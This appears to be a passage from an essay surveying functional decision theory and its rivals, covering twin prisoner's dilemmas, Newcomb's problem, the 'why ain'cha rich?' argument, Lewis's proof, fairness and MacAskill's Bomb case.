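Superrationality and FDT also differ over what would justify expecting the other player to make the same choice. Hofstadter infers it from the players' shared rationality in a symmetric game. An FDT agent needs the other player's act to depend on the function she is computing. This doesn't require a symmetric game, since Newcomb's predictor has a quite different task from hers, or rational players, since the acts of two copies of a foolish program also depend on the same function. But it isn't enough for the other player to be intelligent,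 because a causal decision theorist may reason as carefully as she does, use a different procedure, and defect.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compares how an FDT agent plays against a twin and against a CDT player. The dilemma pays 7 each for mutual cooperation, 4 each for mutual defection, 10 to a lone defector and 1 to a lone cooperator. FDT twins cooperate. Against a CDT player, the FDT agent finds no arrow from her decision function to her opponent's act, so she holds that act fixed, as a CDT agent would, and defects. Hofstadter would probably also defect against an opponent he knew to be a causal theorist, since he grants that players should defect if their decisions are independent. His view differs from FDT on when players should assume that their decisions are dependent.

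His own experiment supports FDT's caution. He had told his friends that they were all about equally bright, yet fourteen defected and six cooperated. He later wished his letter had stressed their rationality more, which might have produced more agreement. Each cooperator earned $15, but if no one else's choice depended on hers, she would have earned $39 by defecting.

The payoffs also affect how close the likeness has to be. In a two-player game with Hofstadter's amounts, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better only when r is above 5/7. The thresholds for three versions of the dilemma follow from the same calculation:

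| Version | Both cooperate | Both defect | Lone defector | Lone cooperator | Matching chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $0 | above 50.05% |
| Hofstadter, two players | $3 | $1 | $5 | $0 | above 71.4% |
| Soares and Fallenstein | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | above 75% |

Soares and Fallenstein recommend cooperating with an opponent guaranteed to make the same choice 90% of the time. With their payoffs, the expected payoff is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

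With twenty players, an FDT agent has to consider how many of the other nineteen, k, would mirror her choice. If the rest will defect whatever she does, cooperating earns her 3k dollars and defecting earns her $19, so she should cooperate if k is at least 7. If the rest will cooperate whatever she does, cooperating earns her $57 and defecting earns her k + 5(19 − k), or 95 − 4k, dollars. In that case k must be at least 10, because she could exploit the players who don't mirror her. If the rest split as Hofstadter's friends did, with 30% cooperating, a k of 8 is enough, since cooperating is then worth about $33.90 and defecting about $32.20.

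So she can cooperate in a group made up mostly of people who reason differently. The mirrors don't need to resemble her in other ways either. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* points out that cooperation requires only a shared decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind.

Topper suggests that if there is only one way to build an optimal agent, then optimal agents who meet ought to be twins. Hofstadter's inference would then satisfy FDT's requirement, because shared rationality would guarantee a shared function. But this assumes that ideal reasoners converge on a single decision theory, which human decision theorists have not done.

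### Whether there is a fact about which function a system runs

FDT's requirement is stricter than Hofstadter's, but it may also be less definite. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that no objective fact determines whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when the ordinary one would not. If the sign has its usual meaning there, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, the two calculators compute the same function in different notations. The physical workings of the calculators don't determine which description is right. MacAskill concludes that FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

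A defender of FDT can reply that the two displays vary together under either description, so anyone who knows what one shows can work out what the other shows. In the dilemma, the agent needs to know which of her twin's acts goes with each of her own, and relabelling the twin's outputs doesn't change which acts go together.

MacAskill's other version of the objection is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to map its states onto the steps of a computation. Under some mapping, part of the US economy might happen to run the agent's decision function. When she supposed that the function had a different output, she would also have to suppose a different economy. She needs a principle for ignoring such accidental matches, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't supply one.

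### A clone she cares about

Schwarz offers a way to get cooperation without FDT. In his example, Twinky and her clone each serve 5 years if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10 years. A selfish Twinky who follows CDT confesses. But suppose she cares as much about her clone's sentence as about her own, and so wants to minimise their total. If the clone stays silent, Twinky's silence makes the total 2 years instead of 10. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years either way. Silence now dominates, so CDT recommends it.

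In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she would need to care much less about her twin. Cooperating costs her $1,000 and gives the twin another $1,000,000, whatever the twin does, so under CDT she should cooperate if she values a dollar for the twin at more than a tenth of a cent for herself.

Schwarz is responding to the idea that evolution should have favoured agents who cooperate against CDT's advice. He points out that it could instead have favoured agents who follow CDT and care about others. This is a plausible account of much human cooperation, but it changes the problem. Schwarz stipulates at the start that neither prisoner cares what happens to the other, and Yudkowsky and Soares's dollar payoffs already represent everything the agent values. Cooperation by an agent who cares about her twin therefore doesn't show what a selfish agent should do in the original problem. The two kinds of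 agent also behave differently when the opponent is certain to defect. A CDT agent who cares enough about her opponent still cooperates, while an FDT agent doesn't.

### Carlsmith's deterministic copies

In *Can you control the past?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case that avoids both difficulties. He asks the reader to imagine being a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself and doesn't care about copies of itself. The authorities make a perfect copy, move it far away, and give both systems exactly the same inputs in simulation. Each can either send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. The copy is so far away that even a signal travelling at the speed of light would arrive too late to affect its choice.

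By stipulation, Schwarz's caring agent is absent. MacAskill's calculators are less troubling here too, because the two systems go through the same states in the same order, and any interpretation applied to both will assign them the same algorithm. (Accidental matches elsewhere in the world remain a problem for FDT.)

Each system also has a whiteboard. If one writes a sentence on its board, the same sentence appears on the other's. Neither could make the boards differ, even if offered ten million dollars, because both systems would try the same tricks. Carlsmith concludes that each in effect controls what the other does, and that defecting is "totally crazy".

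He also argues that a system following CDT chooses by figures it shouldn't expect to come true. Suppose it is 99% sure that its copy will defect. It then values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. But barring a malfunction, a system that cooperates gets $1,000,000 and one that defects gets $1,000. A causal theorist can reply that the figures measure what each act would add, given what the copy is already going to do, and aren't forecasts of the payoff. On that measure, defecting still adds $1,000.

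One reader of the essay objected that the choice Carlsmith describes isn't open either. If the program is going to defect, mutual cooperation is just as inconsistent with the program as a mismatch would be. This is the problem of counterpossibles again. Carlsmith holds that in a deterministic world the past already fixes every choice, but the agent still has to decide. If that doesn't stop her from deciding whether to make a sandwich, it shouldn't stop her from deciding what she and her copy will both do. The causal theorist will point out that the agent can cause a sandwich to exist, but nothing she does causes her copy to cooperate.

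Carlsmith uses the twin case to argue against CDT. It doesn't specifically support FDT, since a follower of EDT also cooperates. He finds it more convincing than Newcomb's problem as an argument against CDT. He takes one box in Newcomb's problem but isn't attached to the idea that this is the only rational choice, whereas he finds it hard to take defecting on a perfect copy seriously.

He thinks the argument survives small differences, such as a blue hat for one system and a red hat for the other, as long as their choices remain strongly correlated. He is less sure about a light that shows one of them that its copy has already chosen. The systems then have different inputs, and the one that sees the light may reason that the other's choice is fixed, so it might as well defect. In a postscript, Hofstadter asked his friends a similar question: what would they do if the other nineteen had sent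 in their answers a week earlier? Hofstadter's argument recommends the same choice whether or not the others have already answered, because he thinks reason leads everyone to the same answer. An FDT agent has to work out whether her function's output when she sees the light is informative about its output when she doesn't.

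## Whether getting richer shows that the choice is rational

People who take one box usually leave with a million dollars, and people who take both usually leave with a thousand. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with this: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? With a 99% accurate predictor, the "why ain'cha rich?" argument runs as follows:

1. Agents who one-box in Newcomb's problem end up with $990,000 on average.
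2. Agents who two-box end up with $11,000 on average.
3. So one-boxers end up far richer, on average, than two-boxers.
4. The agent knows this before she chooses.
5. Therefore it is irrational for her to two-box.

If the argument works, it counts against CDT as well as against two-boxing. It also applies to the twin prisoner's dilemma, where twins who cooperate end up richer than twins who defect.

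Success doesn't always show that someone chose well, since a lottery winner may have been foolish to buy the ticket. The argument accounts for luck by comparing averages that the agent can foresee. But it conflicts with FDT in the smoking lesion problem. People who refrain average $990,000 and smokers average $11,000, and the agent knows this too, so the same reasoning implies that smoking is irrational, yet FDT recommends it.

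Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this by comparing the followers of different theories rather than the people who make different choices. EDT followers never smoke, with or without the lesion, so they get cancer as often as FDT followers and miss the pleasure of smoking. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, FDT followers find the box full far more often than CDT followers.

### Lewis's reply and his proof

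Lewis answers the taunt by saying that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. When they chose, there was no million in front of them, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". If a good predictor rewards people it expects to be irrational, irrational people will be rich and rational people won't.

Lewis asked whether one-boxers had to accept this moral too. If a predictor could do the same to any theory of rationality, one-boxers would have no special reason to boast. He concluded that a predictor could not do this to EDT.

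Suppose a reliable predictor announces that it will fill the opaque box exactly when it expects the agent to make the choice that EDT calls irrational. Let a be the probability that the box is full given that she one-boxes, and b the probability given that she two-boxes. EDT favours one-boxing when a − b is more than 0.001. There are three cases:

- If a − b is less than 0.001, EDT calls one-boxing irrational, so the predictor rewards it. Then a is close to 1 and b is close to 0, which makes a − b close to 1.
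- If a − b is exactly 0.001, neither choice is irrational, so the predictor never fills the box. Then a and b are both 0, which makes a − b equal to 0.
- If a − b is more than 0.001, EDT calls two-boxing irrational, so the predictor rewards that. Then a is close to 0 and b is close to 1, which makes a − b close to −1.

A predictor that rewards choices EDT considers irrational would be contradictory, because promising a large enough reward for a choice makes that choice rational according to EDT. A predictor can reward choices CDT considers irrational, since two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead in the causal calculation even when the predictor promises to reward predicted one-boxers.

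Some people suggested to Lewis that an agent could be certain of doing whatever was rational according to EDT, infer that there was no million, and so take both boxes. He replied that an agent who is still deliberating can't be certain what she will do.

Lewis called the dispute a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently say that ending up poorer doesn't show they chose irrationally, and one-boxers can consistently disagree, since nobody can make one-boxers foreseeably poor for choosing rationally by their own standard.

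### How far the proof protects FDT

Lewis's proof can be adapted to FDT by replacing a with m, the probability that the box would be full if the agent's decision function output "one box", and b with n, the probability that it would be full if the function output "two boxes". If the prediction depends on the function's output, the same three contradictions follow, but the adapted argument has two gaps.

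The prediction may not depend on an FDT follower's output. Suppose the predictor fills the box for people with an inherited trait that they can't detect in themselves, and most people with the trait happen to one-box. One-boxers are richer on average, but her output doesn't affect whether the box is full, so m and n are equal and she takes both boxes. If someone asks why she isn't rich, she has to answer, as Lewis did, that the money was reserved for people with the trait.

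The other gap appears when the reward depends on what FDT itself recommends. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent is always punished, because if her output were different, the copy's would be too. Followers of other theories may avoid punishment. Lewis's proof assumes that the irrational choice stays the same while the agent compares her options, but here it changes with the option she considers. A predictor could therefore run FDT, pay whoever does the opposite, and announce this in advance without contradiction.

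### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory can win when someone sets out to punish its followers. They imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to choose the act that comes first alphabetically. A predictor who pays only its followers will make them rich, but that doesn't make the theory sensible. A causal theorist can say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem likewise makes one-boxers rich without making one-boxing rational.

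Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the alphabetical predictor rewards people for how they decide, while Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will choose. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. It would be unfair, for instance, to pay people a million dollars now because they would two-box if they ever faced Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

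They admit that they can't define fairness exactly. For example, a person who punishes anyone for making the same choice as a copy of an FDT agent responds only to what people do, yet the game seems rigged against FDT. They suggest judging a CDT agent by how she would do if the copy were of a CDT agent instead, but they have no general way of finding such counterparts.

Schwarz objects that the definition of a fair problem leaves open what "depends" means. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often outperform FDT in fair problems. On a causal theorist's reading, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent can't control. FDT does best in many fair problems only on a reading tailored to FDT. The distinction between rewarding a choice and rewarding a way of choosing answers the alphabetical example, but it can't be used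 to decide between FDT and CDT.

### Who had the opportunity to get rich

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells defends Lewis's reply with a game called Bluecomb. An observer fills the opaque box if the player seems to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer despite forgoing $1,000 a month, because Blue had opportunities that Green lacked.

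Wells treats the "why ain'cha rich?" argument as an inference to the best explanation, which concludes that one-boxers are rich because they choose rationally. But Wells thinks that if Newcomb's predictor scans brains for a neural property that most one-boxers have, a better explanation is that people with this property more often have a million dollars in front of them.

An FDT follower takes both boxes in Bluecomb, as she does against any predictor who looks only at eye colour. She treats the brain scan the same way unless it detects the reasoning she will use to choose. In that case she thinks her opportunity depends on her output, so the comparison with Bluecomb fails. Wells can reply that she had the property the scan detects before she chose and can't remove it now.

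Wells accepts that wealth is good evidence of rationality when everyone has the same opportunities. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice, and players can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Taking it for free gains $1,000 on average and paying loses $2,000, so the payers are poorer because they chose badly.

Wells adds a predictor and a light to this game to make it a case against EDT. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the player to take it for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects her to pay. Otherwise, a coin toss determines whether the light is on. The player may look at the light, or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

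Suppose the predictor is perfect. If an EDT follower sees the light on, she expects to gain $3,000 by paying for the box and about $2,667 by taking it for free. If she sees it off, she expects to lose about $3,667 by paying and about $4,000 by taking it for free. She would pay for the box either way, so she spends $2,000 to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT follower looks, takes the box for free, and gains $1,000 on average. An FDT follower does the same, because neither her choice nor the prediction affects what is in the box. In this game, FDT followers therefore do better than EDT followers but no better than CDT followers.

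### Erica and Chloe look for a fair comparison

*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow, 2019) is a dialogue in which Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer, discuss what would count as a fair comparison. Their predictor is 90% reliable and the transparent box holds $10,000, so one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $110,000. Chloe complains that Erica had more money in front of her. She mentions Fred, who saw $100 in one cup and $10 in another and took only the $100. He left richer than Erica, whose first cup had been empty, but Chloe and Erica agree that he should have taken the $10 as well.

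Erica answers that Fred faced a better choice than she did. She would compare people only if they have the same options, beliefs and desires, and by that standard she and Chloe faced the same choice with the boxes. Chloe would instead compare how each of them would do with the same money in the boxes, in which case two-boxing always earns $10,000 more.

Chloe's rule fails in a game with two doors. The predictor puts $100 behind the door it expects the player not to open, and it is right 80% of the time. Whichever door the player opens, she averages $20 and could have averaged $80 by opening the other one, so both choices are wrong under the rule. Chloe tries comparing strategies that mix the two choices, but to give them all the same opportunities, she has to pretend that the predictor can't foresee what the player will do.

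In the end, Chloe judges a choice by how much wealth it creates, not by how much the chooser ends up with. Two-boxing creates $10,000 that one-boxing gives up. But this rule gives a strange result in a game with two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if a 90% reliable predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. Always taking X earns $10 on average, and always taking Y earns $20. Chloe still prefers X, because a player who takes X would have gotten only $10 more on average from Y, while a player who takes Y would have gotten $70 more on average from X. An FDT follower takes Y if the prediction depends on her output.

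So a causal theorist can connect rationality with money, but Chloe's way recommends an envelope that foreseeably pays half as much. Erica's way counts the million as something a one-boxer earned, which Chloe denies. Even if they agreed that a fair comparison should hold fixed everything the choice makes no difference to, they would still disagree about whether the choice makes a difference to the million.

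### Whether a rational theory should recommend itself

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a correct theory should endorse its own use, which CDT doesn't do. A CDT follower would give up CDT for future problems of this kind if she could, just as she would bind herself to one-boxing before a prediction, though she would still two-box in any problem already under way. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept this. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that advises people to stop using it is unlikely to be the right account of rationality. They add that everyone should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, since it would be odd to keep the correct theory from her for fear that learning it would make her do worse.

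MacAskill replies that his hopes for her would depend on the world and on what he knew. If long-dead predictors had filled opaque boxes and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew the contents and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. In a world where people burned FDT followers at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT recommends itself in fair problems, so this argument also relies on the notion of fairness, which they can't define.

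MacAskill also distinguishes a standard of success from a method for achieving it. Checkmate decides who wins at chess, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, CDT could be right about which acts are rational even if people would do better by using another method. He suggests judging both acts and character by their effects. Defecting might then be the rational act in a prisoner's dilemma, even though it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates, especially if others can tell.

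### Acts, dispositions and lifetimes

Which theory makes people richer therefore depends on what one compares. Hofstadter's defectors earned more than his cooperators, but everyone would have earned more if all twenty had cooperated. Schwarz similarly notes that a CDT follower gets $1,000 more in a single decision with the boxes already filled, while an FDT follower may do better over a lifetime because predictors offer her better choices. An engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would take these lifetime effects into account, but which theory did better would still depend on whom the agent was going to meet.

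Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT followers seem to do worse over a lifetime. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he is worse off than a CDT follower who has none. A reader replied that FDT makes such a man more likely to exist. This is an advantage only if the comparison includes people who were never born.

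Schwarz would judge theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. By this test, selfish CDT followers generally do better. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

### Giving up a payoff in plain sight

In some variants, FDT recommends an option that the agent knows will leave her worse off. In one, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 when she sees that both are full. If both are full, CDT and EDT recommend taking both. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 because it values leaving it at $990,010 and taking it at $11,000, assuming that she would take both boxes if the second were empty. In MacAskill's Bomb, the agent can take Left, which contains a bomb that will burn her to death, or pay $100 to take Right, which is empty. A long-dead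 predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left because it expected her to take Right. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. FDT recommends taking Left, even though she knows the bomb is there. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should tell an agent who is certain of the outcomes to choose the best one.

Demski replies that the choice looks bizarre only because MacAskill describes the problem from the point where the agent has already seen the bomb. He would score policies, which specify what she does in response to each thing she might see, by the probabilities before she saw anything. If she values avoiding this death at D dollars, a policy of taking Left even when she sees a bomb there has an expected cost of D/10²⁴ dollars, and a policy of taking Right costs about $100. Left is the better policy unless D is above 10²⁶. Demski adds that anyone who poses a decision problem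 should say how agents get into it, so that others can judge how those agents do across the whole set-up.

MacAskill objects that someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches, and has since found that she prefers hummus, shouldn't choose by her old probabilities. Demski answers that the best policy is to choose whichever she turns out to prefer, which here is hummus. This answer removes the counterexample and makes precise the claim that FDT gets the most utility. But it doesn't show that an agent who sees a bomb should still care how her policy would have scored before she saw it. A causal theorist can agree that taking Left was the better policy to have and still deny that it is now the rational act.

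In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Elias Schmied proposes keeping FDT's choices without calling them rational. Everyone agrees that it can help to commit oneself before a predictor makes its prediction. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps this commitment will act as FDT recommends, even in Bomb, out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied thinks this framing ultimately fails because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions, but hopes it will make the choices easier to accept. Wei Dai, whose earlier work influenced FDT, objects that Schmied gives up the word "rational" too soon, since nobody has yet ruled out a simpler view on which people should always do what is rational.

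Also, if a CDT follower first thinks of the commitment after the predictor has left, it gives her no reason to one-box, but FDT still recommends one-boxing.
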